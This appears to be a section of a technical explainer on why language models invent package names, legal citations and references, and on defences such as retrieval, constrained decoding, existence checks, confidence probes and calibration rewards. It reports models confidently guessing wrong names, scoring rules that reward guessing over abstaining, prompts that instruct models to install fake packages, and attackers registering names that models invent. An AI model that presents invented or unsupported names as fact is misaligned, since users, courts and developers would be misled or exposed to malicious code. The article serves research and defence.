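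The same problem affects comparisons between groups. People who represent themselves account for most of the US entries, but this doesn't show that their filings are more likely to contain fakes, because they may file more documents written with AI. Similarly, ChatGPT may lead the list of named tools only because more people use it.

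## Looking names up: retrieval and existence checks

Looking up the invented cases in *Mata* would have exposed them before anyone filed them, and software can look up a package or a DOI in a fraction of a second. A registry also supplies the information that a model lacks about rare names, because it separates real names from fakes that follow the same convention. A system can use a registry at three points:

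- *Before the model answers*, software fetches relevant records and adds them to the prompt. This is called retrieval-augmented generation.
- *While the model writes*, software blocks any token that can't lead to a name in the registry. This is a form of constrained decoding.
- *After the model finishes*, software looks up each name and removes or flags those it can't find. This is an existence check.

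Blocking and checking can guarantee that every name they cover is in the registry, but retrieval can't, because the model can still write any name.

### Retrieval before the answer

A typical retrieval system turns each stored document into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It does the same with the user's question, finds the documents whose numbers are closest, and adds them to the prompt.

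Spracklen and colleagues built a system like this for Python. For each of the 20,000 most popular packages on PyPI, they had Llama 2 write five questions that the package could help answer. After removing duplicates, they had about 65,000 statements of the form "Package X could answer questions about Y". For each programming request, the system added the five closest statements to the prompt. The share of invented packages fell from 16.1% to 12.2% for DeepSeek Coder 6.7B and from 26.3% to 13.4% for CodeLlama 7B.

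One likely reason for the modest improvement is that the database covered only a small part of PyPI. Popular packages are also the ones models know best. A request that needed an obscure package would have retrieved five real names that didn't suit it, leaving the model to rely on its memory.

### When documentation helps and when it hurts

Jain and colleagues tested retrieval on cloud functions, using the same tasks that showed how badly models do on rare ones. The model first wrote a trial call. Software searched the documentation for functions with similar names, added what it found to the prompt, and had the model write the call again. To imitate an imperfect search, the team made it return the right function's documentation only half the time. The table shows GPT-4o's share of valid calls, grouped by how often each function appears in public code:

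| Documentation supplied | Over 100 appearances | 11 to 100 | 10 or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 93.7% | 78.7% | 38.6% |
| Always | 54.6% | 53.3% | 47.9% |
| Only when needed | 94.2% | 82.0% | 55.4% |

When the team always supplied documentation, all three results were close to 50%, the share of prompts that contained the right page. GPT-4o apparently followed whatever documentation it got. That helped with rare functions, which it got right less than half the time on its own, but made it much worse on common ones. Documentation also hurt a smaller model, StarCoder2-3B, on common functions unless the search found the right page more than 80% of the time. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at ignoring an irrelevant page.

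In the last row, the system fetched documentation if the function in the trial call was missing from the index, or if the model had given any token of the function's name a probability below 0.8. With GPT-4o, it did so for 3% of common functions and 51% of rare ones.

The content of the documentation mattered too. StarCoder2-3B made valid calls 41.8% of the time without documentation. With a search that always found the right page, the rate rose to 52.7% when the model was given only the function's name and 86.8% when it was also given the arguments. A list of valid names would therefore help much less with functions than with packages, since an install command needs only the package's name.

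### Seven defences compared

In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, Djire, Barr and colleagues (August 2026) compared retrieval with six other defences that don't require retraining. They asked eight open models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, to list useful packages for 1,000 requests in each of Python, JavaScript, Ruby and Rust. They counted a name as invented if it was in neither the language's registry nor its standard library, the modules that come with the language.

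The table shows the share of named packages that were invented, giving every model and language equal weight:

| Defence | How it works | All languages | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Samples at a temperature of 1 | 29.7% | 23.4% |
| Retrieval | Adds package information from the registry to the prompt | 18.1% | 36.1% |
| Greedy decoding | Always takes the top token | 25.6% | 18.2% |
| Self-refinement | Has the model criticise and revise its answer | 25.6% | 18.1% |
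| Nudging | Uses another model's tokens where the first is unsure | 26.5% | 18.5% |
| Contrastive decoding | Favours tokens that a weaker model rates lower | 29.8% | 24.8% |
| Active layer-contrastive decoding | Applies DoLa (below) only at uncertain tokens | 33.8% | 29.3% |
| DoLa | Favours tokens that gain probability in the model's later layers | 38.0% | 35.0% |

Retrieval did best overall and lowered the rate of invented names in 24 of the 32 combinations of model and language. Across all the Python packages that the models named, the invented share fell from 24.7% with no defence to 11.5% with retrieval. But in JavaScript, retrieval made seven of the eight models worse, including Gemma 3 1B, whose rate rose from 33.7% to 60.9%. Djire and colleagues suspect the npm index or the search settings, but didn't identify the fault. If they are right, the result is weak evidence about JavaScript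 itself, but it shows that a faulty retrieval system can be worse than none.

DoLa's poor average comes entirely from the two DeepSeek models, which invented about 83% of the packages they named. For the other six models, DoLa lowered the average share of invented packages from about 29% to 23%. Nudging also failed on DeepSeek, but on the other six it matched retrieval, at about 17%. However, nudging reduced the number of Python packages named across all eight models from about 80,000 to 18,000, so some of the improvement may have come with a loss of useful suggestions.

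In a second experiment, the prompts included instructions to install made-up packages. The average failure rate for Python was 73% without a defence and 38% with retrieval. For Rust, retrieval raised the rate for six of the eight models. Retrieval adds real package names to the prompt, but it doesn't indicate that the requested package is fake.

These results may not apply to the much larger models that most people use, which already invent fewer packages. The team also tested retrieval only on lists of packages, so its effect on complete programs is unknown.

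### Blocking invalid names as the model writes

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PackMonitor*, describe a system that makes it impossible for a model to write an invented name in certain places. It works as follows:

1. In advance, the system compiles the 706,618 package names on PyPI into a map of which characters can follow each possible beginning of a name.
2. While the model writes, a parser watches for `pip install` inside a block of code.
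3. Once the command appears, the system checks every possible next token. If adding a token would produce text that no package name begins with, the system sets that token's probability to zero.
4. The system allows a space or line break, which ends the name, only if the text so far is a complete package name.
5. When the command ends, the model can write freely again.

In tests without PackMonitor, five models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters invented between 3.3% and 8.4% of the packages they recommended. With PackMonitor, they invented none. The design guarantees this as long as the list is correct, so the more informative result is that answers took only 7% to 28% longer, which makes the system practical. In the same tests, retrieval lowered DeepSeek-Coder's rate of invented packages only from 8.4% to 5.8% and barely changed Qwen2.5-Coder's.

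The result of zero applies only to names that follow `pip install` in a chat answer. PackMonitor doesn't check import statements, the files where projects list their packages, or the explanation around the code. Liu and colleagues say it could work with other registries, such as npm, but they tested only PyPI.

Blocking an invented name can also lead the model to a real package that does something else. Protocol Buffers, a Google data format, has a Python module called `google.protobuf`, but the package is called `protobuf`. Suppose a model has already written `pip install google-` and gives "protobuf" a probability of 0.7, "auth" 0.2 and "cloud" 0.1. If no package name begins with `google-protobuf`, PackMonitor blocks "protobuf", and the probability of "auth" rises to 0.2/0.3, or about 0.67. The user would then probably get `google-auth`, a library for logging in to Google services, instead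 of `protobuf`.

Because the install command works with PackMonitor, the user may not notice a mistake that a failed install would have revealed. The tests counted invented names and measured speed and general coding ability, but not whether the packages suited the request. A safer design might let the model delete the beginning of the name and try again, or report that it can't identify the right package.

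### Checking names afterwards

An existence check extracts the names from a finished answer, puts them in the registry's standard form and looks each one up. If a name is missing, the system can warn the user, delete the name or ask the model to try again. The check works with any model, including those that don't let outsiders change token probabilities.

An existence check must compare each name with the right record. Python's `os` and `math` modules, for example, come with the language and aren't on PyPI. Djire and colleagues found that checking only PyPI would have raised the Python rate without a defence from 24.7% to 32.3%, so nearly a quarter of its warnings would have been false.

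An existence check also misses real names used wrongly. When Jain and colleagues supplied documentation only if the function in the model's trial call didn't exist, StarCoder2-3B made valid calls to rare functions 36.0% of the time, compared with 46.1% when they always supplied it. In some trial calls, the model had used a real function but the wrong one, or the right function with the wrong arguments, and the check missed both errors.

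Spracklen and colleagues call this kind of filtering ineffective as a defence, because an attacker can register an invented name, which will then pass the check. They are right about names that attackers have registered. But people registered only about 1% of the invented names that Churilov tracked for six months, so a check would have caught nearly all of them, preventing failed installations and wasted time. However, an attacker will choose the names that models repeat most often, so the few that pass could do the most damage.

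One answer is to check names against a list of trusted packages instead of the whole registry. Spracklen and colleagues consider this more effective but "blunt and reactive", since someone has to keep the list up to date. That may be acceptable for a company that already approves the packages its programmers use. PackMonitor can also use such a list. A check could also flag any package first published after the model's training data ends, because the model can't have learned about it from that data. This would catch many packages that attackers register in response to a model's suggestions, but it would also flag legitimate new ones.

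### Real cases that don't support the claim

A legal citation can pass an existence check and still mislead the court. Legal research companies have promoted retrieval as a cure for hallucination, and LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" linked citations. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (*Hallucination-Free?*, 2024) tested this claim in spring 2024.

Researchers put 202 questions to three tools that retrieve legal documents before answering. They filed the questions with the Open Science Foundation beforehand so that they couldn't later pick ones the tools got wrong. There were 80 general research questions, 70 about a particular court or period, 30 about simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 that contained a false assumption. An answer counted as hallucinated if it made a false statement or cited a source that didn't support its claim. Refusals and answers without proper citations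 counted as incomplete.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |

All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without retrieval. Westlaw's tool also wrote the longest answers, which gave it more chances to make a mistake. Its answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI.

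These figures count both nonexistent sources and misread ones, so they don't measure how often the tools invent cases. The examples suggest that most of the errors were misreadings, and none of the 20 in the paper's tables is a nonexistent case. The closest is a paragraph that Westlaw's tool attributed to the federal bankruptcy rules, which contain no such paragraph. However, retrieval doesn't rule out invented cases. Magesh and colleagues mention a 2024 report that Lexis+ AI had cited cases decided in 2025.

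A real citation can even make a planted name more convincing. When the team asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, the tool cited *Luther v. Locke*. The case exists, but a different judge wrote the opinion. The tool probably retrieved it because the plaintiff was named William Luther.

The causes differed between tools. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the hallucinated answers from Lexis+ AI but only 20% of those from Westlaw's tool. In 61% of Westlaw's hallucinated answers, the tool made a reasoning error, often after retrieving documents that seemed relevant. In one answer, it stated the opposite of what the Supreme Court decided in *Robers v. United States*. A better search would therefore prevent only some of these errors.

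The tools have changed since 2024, but similar errors still reach the courts. The Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026) concerns two briefs in an appeal against a drug sentence. A member of the lawyer's staff had uploaded documents to CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI platform, which produced the first drafts. The judges became suspicious because one brief had the file name "CoCounsel Skill Results". They then found three quotations that don't appear in the sources cited. The main brief also said that the court had reversed a longer sentence in *United States v. Washington*, when the court had upheld that sentence.

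Every source at issue was real, so an existence check would have found nothing wrong. The Sixth Circuit held that citing real authorities "does not absolve" the lawyer. Citing a study by Magesh and colleagues, it warned that lawyers must verify the output of AI tools, even those from trusted companies. The court removed the lawyer from the case, refused to pay him for the appeal and referred the matter for possible discipline.

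Lookup can still help if it retrieves the text of a decision as well as confirming that the decision exists. A program that searched the cited sources for the quoted words would have caught all three false quotations. The mistake about *Washington* is harder to catch, because a person or another model has to read the decision and identify its outcome.

### Gaps and fakes in the registry

Registries omit some real names. A bibliographic database may lack a small publisher's books, and PyPI doesn't list a company's private packages. Lists also go out of date. If PackMonitor's list is a month old, the model can't recommend a package published last week. Developers can reduce these gaps by updating the list often and adding private names to it. For references and court cases, a check can search several databases and label a missing name "unverified" instead of "fake".

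Fake entries in a registry are a harder problem because they pass the check. The false journal papers on Zenodo, for example, have working DOIs. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes how legal databases have also taken in fake cases. When Judge Castel published his order in *Mata*, he attached the fake *Varghese* opinion, with a watermark telling readers not to cite it. Westlaw and Lexis imported the full text, and their software added links from its citations to other fake cases. Within a few days, both companies had replaced the text with an image.

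Both databases have also occasionally linked a fake case to the real case at the same volume and page. Both companies now put a warning on court decisions that discuss invented citations. As of June 5, 2026, 889 decisions on Lexis and 797 on Westlaw had one. Lexis is adding labels that show which part of a citation is fake. These measures seem to work for *Varghese*, which the UNC Law Library found in only one later decision, where it was an example of the danger of fake cases. But they work only after a court has identified the fake.

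### When the model doesn't use the search

A registry helps only if the model consults it and uses the result. Web search made no consistent difference in Xu and colleagues' test of scholarly references, and Rao and colleagues found that systems with search still cite some web addresses that probably never existed. Their test included deep-research agents, which search the web repeatedly before writing a report.

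Developers can have a separate program look up every reference before the user sees the answer, whether or not the model searched. The program can also open each web address and compare the title on the page with the title in the reference. This would catch dead links and links to the wrong paper, but checking whether the paper supports the claim would still require reading it.

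## Calibration: whether a model's confidence exposes invented names

Some kinds of name have no registry and are slow to check by hand, so it would help if a model's confidence showed which ones to distrust. Confidence does help to some extent. GPT-4 Turbo identified most of its own invented packages as fake when asked about them, and the best models rarely claimed to know invented bacteria. But even a perfectly calibrated confidence score can be useless for telling invented names from real ones.

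### Calibration without discrimination

Suppose a model names 1,000 packages that fit the same naming convention, and gives each an 80% chance of existing. If 800 of them exist, the model is perfectly calibrated on these names. But its scores don't discriminate between real and invented names, because they are all the same. A filter that accepts names scored above 75% lets through all 200 invented names, and raising the threshold to 85% rejects the 800 real ones as well.

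Now suppose a second model gives every real name 40% and every invented name 30%. Its calibration is terrible, but a threshold of 35% separates the two groups perfectly. Three common measures judge these models differently:

| Measure | 80% for every name | 40% for real, 30% for invented |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error (0 is best) | 0 | 0.54 |
| Brier score (0 is best) | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| AUROC (1 is best) | 0.5 | 1 |

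Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and the share of names that are real. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a real name and 0 for an invented one. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the chance that a random real name receives higher confidence than a random invented one. Ties count as half, so guessing gives 0.5.

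The first model has the better Brier score, but it is useless as a filter because it gives real and invented names the same confidence, and no relabelling can separate them. Anyone with a few checked names could correct the second model's scores by relabelling 40% as 100% and 30% as 0%.

The first model is the natural result when only the convention is available. Kalai and Vempala's theorem assumes that the training text doesn't distinguish unseen real names from unseen fake ones. In that case, the best possible confidence in an unseen name is the share of unseen names that are real. A score can do better only if it reflects something besides the convention, such as whether the model has seen the name before.

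### Measuring confidence

*Token probability* is the signal that takes the least extra computation, because the software already calculates it. A detector can average the log probabilities of a name's tokens, or measure how widely the model spread its probability at each step. However, a low probability may reflect uncertainty about wording. For example, a model could split its probability between "Board of Education" and "Bd. of Educ." when both refer to the same case.

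*Stated confidence* is a number the model writes when asked how sure it is. In a variant called P(True), the model judges whether its answer is true, and the detector uses the probability of the token "True".

*Agreement across samples* requires asking the same question several times. The score is the share of answers that match the most common one.

*Semantic entropy* improves on agreement by grouping answers that mean the same thing. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* describes the method. Software samples ten answers and puts two in the same group if each implies the other. It then calculates

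$$H=-\sum_c p_c\ln p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the share of answers in group *c*. (When token probabilities are available, they can replace the simple shares.) If the ten answers form groups of five, three and two, the entropy is 1.03. It is 2.30 if all ten differ and 0 if they all agree. The grouping sometimes goes wrong. When some answers dated the launch of a television service to 1998 and others to 1 October 1998, the method treated the model as uncertain.

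Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.79. Entropy without grouping scored 0.69, P(True) 0.70 and a classifier trained on the models' activations 0.69. Sampling ten answers takes a lot of compute, so *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains a linear probe to estimate semantic entropy from the activations.

*Linear probes* can also learn to predict errors directly. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* trained them on long answers, including answers to legal questions and requests for references. Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web for each name, date and citation in those answers and labelled it as supported or unsupported. On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, a probe reached an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for an adapted version of semantic entropy. Training some extra weights in the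 model along with the probe raised the probe's AUROC to 0.90.

At a setting that wrongly flagged 10% of the supported items, the improved probe caught 72% of the unsupported ones. If it did equally well on the 1,000 packages, it would flag 144 of the 200 invented names and 80 of the 800 real ones. The invented share of the names that passed would fall from 20% to about 7%, a useful reduction. When the team used a probe to block doubtful answers to short factual questions, reducing hallucinations meaningfully also meant blocking about half of the correct answers.

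The team labeled an item as hallucinated if Claude found too little information to decide, so the probe may have learned partly to flag names that are obscure rather than invented.

### Errors that vary and errors that repeat

Agreement between samples and semantic entropy expose an error only if the model's wrong answers vary. If all ten samples give the same fake name, their semantic entropy is zero.

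Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured the difference. They sampled 15 answers to each question at a temperature of 0.5. They called an error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the model's top answer. The table gives the range of AUROC scores for four models on two sets of trivia and science questions:

| Detector | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
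|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe on the model's activations | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Same probe plus one on a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Semantic entropy was bound to fail on the repeated errors because the team had chosen them for their lack of variation. Its score can fall below 0.5 because some correct answers do vary. The drop in the probes' performance is more informative because the definition of repeated errors doesn't require it. It suggests that repeated errors also look more like correct answers inside the model.

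Repeated errors are common enough to matter. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that about 12% of Llama 3 8B's hallucinations on one set of questions were identical across ten runs. According to *Semantic Energy* (2025), nearly half of the unanimous answers in some datasets are wrong. Lower temperatures make the problem worse. *HACK* (2025) found more low-entropy hallucinations at a temperature of 0.5 than at 1. In Tan and colleagues' tests, larger models made far fewer errors that varied, but about as many that repeated. Agreement may therefore become less useful as models improve.

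When Spracklen and colleagues repeated a request, some invented package names came back every time and others never did. Checking whether repeated answers agree should catch most of the names that never came back and miss those that always did.

Checking whether answers recur should work better for references, because fake ones seldom do. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models for references in four fields, and about 58% of the 69,557 they gave matched a real work. Of the works that a model named at least twice in three runs of the same prompt, 88.9% were real, as were 95.6% of the works that at least three models named. However, such filters favour famous papers, since a model may name an obscure real paper only once.

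Rewording the question can expose some errors that a model repeats under one wording, but Kim and colleagues found that others recur under every paraphrase. Another option is to consult a second model (last row of the table). When Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. A second model may help less with package names, because the five models in Churilov's study often invented the same ones.

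*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning* proposes training models to give more varied answers when they are uncertain. This can help only if the training makes wrong answers vary more than right ones.

### Confident guesses from surnames

Wang and colleagues' experiment with fictional people showed how associations can make a model repeat an error, but it was mainly a test of detectors. Each of the 20,000 people had six attributes, including a birth city, a university and an employer. The surname determined an attribute with probability ρ, and otherwise the attribute was random.

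Suppose there are 100 possible birth cities. If ρ is 0, the best a model can do for an unfamiliar person is give each city a probability of 1%. If ρ is 0.9, it can give one city about 90%, which is nearly as high as for a person it has memorized.

The team trained small models on 10,000 of the people. They then asked the models for the birthplaces of 2,000 people from the training text and of new people made by changing those people's middle names. They tested whether five detectors could tell the two groups of answers apart. Three used token probabilities, one used the model's attention patterns, and one was a linear probe. Some worked well when ρ was 0, but performance fell sharply as ρ rose, and most were of little use at 0.9. The same happened when the team taught the fictional people to SmolLM2-1.7B, an existing language model. Tying the wording of a question to an attribute also hurt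 most of the detectors, including one based on token probability that had been nearly perfect.

Stronger ties also made *refusal fine-tuning*, which trains models to say "I don't know" about unfamiliar people, less effective at every model size tested. As ρ rose, the models correctly answered fewer questions about 5,000 known people, almost entirely because they wrongly refused more of them. In a separate test, training a mid-sized model to refuse questions about one attribute hardly affected its refusals about the others.

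In tests of existing models such as GPT-5, stronger associations on Wikipedia between question and answer raised both the models' stated confidence and the agreement between their answers. The team could run the other detectors only on two smaller open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B. For the most strongly associated answers, most of these detectors did barely better than guessing.

For one question, the model had to name the academic society that elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020. It answered the Association for Computing Machinery, but the right answer was the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. On Wikipedia, "computer scientist" overlaps about eight times as strongly with the wrong answer as with the right one. This part of the study is less conclusive than the synthetic experiment because strongly associated things may also differ in other ways, such as how famous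 they are.

### What the theory shows, and the gap for names

Wang and colleagues also analysed a simplified learner mathematically. Its inputs are points on a sphere, each labelled +1 or −1. In some regions, 99% of the labels are the same, much as a surname might nearly determine a birthplace. Elsewhere the two labels are equally likely and assigned at random, so the learner can only memorize them. The learner's confidence is the size of its output, and a detector flags any output whose size is below a fixed threshold.

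Given enough data, certain learners that fit every training example and still generalise well will provably produce outputs close to 0.98 for new points in the predictable regions, where the average label is 0.99 − 0.01. Any lower threshold therefore lets these points through, although they were not in the training data. A learner that only memorises outputs zero for nearly all new points, which makes unfamiliar points trivial to detect but the learner useless for prediction. The proof covers kernel regression, which approximates very wide neural networks under certain conditions, so it is only suggestive about chatbots.

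In this theory, the confident guesses are nearly always right. The guessed birthplaces would be too if the new people were real, since the surname determines the birthplace 90% of the time. They count as hallucinations because the people don't exist. The synthetic results therefore show that confidence may not distinguish memory from a good guess, which is a narrower problem than failing to distinguish truth from falsehood.

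These errors also differ from invented names, because the experimenters supplied the people's names and the models supplied the false attributes. A naming convention is usually much weaker evidence than the surnames were at high ρ, because most strings that fit the convention are fake. A calibrated model would spread its probability thinly over those strings. The results are most relevant when a model strongly favours one fake name, as happens with some package names.

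### Asking for details that are hard to guess

Confidence can work well if the question asks for something that the name doesn't reveal. Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, had each of six models produce 1,000 titles on topics in computer science. An exact search on Bing found no match for 46.8% of GPT-4's titles. The team then tested two ways for a model to check its own titles without a search:

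- *Direct questions* asked whether the title exists. The score was the share of "yes" answers in ten attempts.
- *Indirect questions* asked who wrote it, in three separate sessions. The model then estimated how much the three lists of authors overlapped.

If a model has learned about a real paper, it should name the same authors each time it is asked, but for an invented title it has to make up the authors, and they will probably change. With GPT-4, this indirect method had an AUROC of 0.88, and the best direct question had 0.89. Indirect questions worked better than direct ones for ChatGPT and Llama 2 70B, but neither method worked well for the smallest Llama model.

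The indirect method failed when the title suggested an author. GPT-4 invented "Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making" and, in all three sessions, credited it to Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote a real textbook called *Introduction to Operations Research*. The method can also reject real papers whose authors the model can't name correctly, a serious limitation because newer models often get co-authors wrong.

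These failures show that the question should ask for a detail the citation doesn't imply, such as which judge wrote the opinion. Asking for the year of a case in volume 925 of the *Federal Reporter* would be a poor test, because a model could infer the year from the volume number.

A self-check should also do better than a classifier that doesn't use the model's confidence. Naser trained one on only the text of references, and it had an AUROC of 0.88, or 0.83 on references from models outside its training set. Agrawal and colleagues tested different references, but the scores suggest that some of a self-check's success could come from the form of a reference rather than from memory of the work.

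### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Developers often train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This makes guessing free and gives the model no reason to report doubt. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence *q* along with its answer, and subtracted a Brier penalty from the reward:

$$R=z-(q-z)^2$$

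Here *z* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is highest when *q* = *p*. For an answer with a 30% chance of being right, stating 30% gives an average reward of 0.09, while stating 90% gives −0.27.

When *q* = *p*, the expected reward is *p*², so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. A logarithmic penalty doesn't have this property, because an answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence would earn 0.

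The team called this method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR) and used it to train Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions. Accuracy was about the same as with the ordinary reward, at 62.1% compared with 63.0%. The table compares several confidence scores on the training task and on six other sets of questions:

| Confidence score | Calibration error | AUROC | Calibration error, other tasks | AUROC, other tasks |
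|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, ordinary reward | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Token probability, ordinary reward | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Separate classifier, ordinary reward | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Stated, RLCR | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR almost eliminated calibration error on the training task, but a random right answer got a higher confidence score than a random wrong one only 69% of the time. Token probability was slightly better at telling right answers from wrong ones, even though its calibration error was 12 times as large. On the other tasks, RLCR did best on both measures, though its calibration error was seven times as large as on the training task.

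The training task may also be easier than recalling names. Each question came with several paragraphs of text, and the team had removed some or all of the relevant ones from two thirds of the questions. The model could often detect from the remaining text that evidence was missing, but a model that names a package from memory has no such text to check.

Later work addresses some of the method's weaknesses. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) gives accuracy and confidence separate rewards. Its confidence target is partly the share of right answers among several attempts at the same question. If two of eight attempts are right, the target's shared part is 25% for all eight. This share is less noisy than whether a single attempt is right, but used alone it would teach the model to give right and wrong attempts the same confidence. The target therefore combines the share with whether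 each attempt is right.

Another problem is that a model learns only from the confidence values it states during training, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out. If it always states 90% or 95%, it never learns that 30% would have received a higher reward. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) also stresses that such a reward creates an incentive for calibration but doesn't guarantee it.

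Damani and colleagues trained models on question answering and mathematics, so their results don't show how well RLCR would work for invented names. A registry could supply the rewards automatically for packages or references. But training can improve discrimination only if the model has retained information that distinguishes real names from invented ones.

### When confidence is worth using

Confidence is most useful for deciding which names to check first. In the example of 1,000 packages, the probe flagged 224 names, including 144 of the 200 fakes. Checking only those would find 72% of the fakes with 22% of the checks. This saves little time for packages, since software can look up all 1,000 almost instantly. It could save a lot of time for festivals or archival documents, where each check may take a person several minutes.

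Agreement across repeated attempts is a reasonable signal for references and page numbers, which tend to change between attempts when the model makes them up. It is a poor defence against slopsquatting, because attackers look for invented package names that models repeat. A filter based on agreement could catch most invented packages and still pass these, which are the most dangerous.

Any threshold also needs testing on the kind of name it will screen, because both RLCR and the probes in Tan and colleagues' study did worse on unfamiliar sets of questions. The test requires names that someone has already checked, so a reliable threshold is hardest to set for kinds of names that have no registry.

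## Training models to abstain or to stop producing invented names

A confidence score is useful only if someone acts on it. Developers can instead train a model to decline to give a name when it is uncertain, or train it to be less likely to generate invented names. Both kinds of training lower the measured rate of invention, but so would training a model to give almost no names. A lower rate therefore means little unless we also know how many real names the model still gives.

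### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A model that guesses a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of a point, so guessing scores better on average than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues proved that under this scoring, abstaining is never the best response, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers, as long as some answer would earn the point. The same applies to a made-up paper title, even though its chance of being right is very small.

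Kalai and colleagues also examined ten influential benchmarks, on subjects from graduate-level science to repairing software. Nine grade answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its rubric may still rank an admission of ignorance below a fair answer that contains hallucinations. Developers choose models and training methods partly by these scores, which the researchers argue leads them to favour models that guess.

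Two OpenAI models show the difference on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| Response | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Declined to answer | 52% | 1% |

The older o4-mini is two percentage points more accurate than GPT-5-thinking-mini, although it gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. Deducting a twentieth of a point for each wrong answer would reverse the ranking, with GPT-5-thinking-mini earning 20.7 points per 100 questions and o4-mini 20.25. When GPT-5-thinking-mini answers, it is right 46% of the time, compared with 24% for o4-mini. The models differ in other ways too, so this isn't a controlled test of abstention.

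### How large the penalty should be

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *L* points. A model whose answer has a probability *p* of being right gains on average by answering if

$$p-(1-p)L>0,\quad\text{that is, if}\quad p>\frac{L}{1+L}$$

To make answering worthwhile only above some confidence *t*, set *L*/(1 + *L*) equal to *t* and solve for *L*:

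$$L=\frac{t}{1-t}$$

For *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. A model that is 75% sure breaks even by answering. At 80% it gains 0.2 points on average, and at 60% it loses 0.6. The 2025 paper gives this penalty as 2, which would put the threshold at 67%. A threshold of 50% needs a penalty of 1, and a threshold of 90% needs a penalty of 9. Giving *t* points for abstaining and nothing for a wrong answer creates the same incentive.

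The right confidence threshold for answering depends on how the answer will be used. An invented package name in an install command can lead someone to install an attacker's code, while an invented name in a list of ideas wastes a few seconds. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating the threshold and the penalty for wrong answers in the question itself. Most earlier tests with penalties left this information out, so the questions didn't specify how cautious a model should be. When the threshold is stated, a single model can perform best at every threshold by answering when its chance of being right is high enough and abstaining otherwise. They want to add these instructions to benchmarks that developers already care about, because a separate hallucination test has little influence beside dozens of tests that reward guessing.

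### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tried this with four models on SimpleQA. They first measured what a simple safeguard does under ordinary scoring. The model answered each question twice and then judged whether the two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. The shares of wrong answers here follow from the published scores:

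| Model | Right, without and with the safeguard | Wrong, without and with the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 61% | 28%, 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49%, 42% | 44%, 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 36% | 47%, 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 34% | 30%, 20% |

The safeguard removed between a third and two thirds of the wrong answers but also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

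The team then told the models how it would score them. With a penalty of one point per error, this alone raised every model's score, and Grok 4's rose from 0.02 to 0.22 points per question. The safeguard raised the scores further, and it helped at every penalty. It also helped when there was no penalty, but for that test the team used a version in which the model picked the better of its two answers and never abstained. That gain is therefore evidence that a second attempt improves accuracy, but not that models can abstain without lowering their scores.

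The models responded to a stated threshold, but they were still far too confident. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so a program that always replied "I don't know" would have beaten them.

### Objections to changing the benchmarks

Kalai and colleagues concede that real users rarely say how sure they want a model to be. A model that abstains correctly when a test states the penalty might go back to guessing in ordinary conversation. The scoring also treats all errors alike, whether the model gets one page number wrong or invents a whole case, and it doesn't account for hedged answers such as "I think it's called…".

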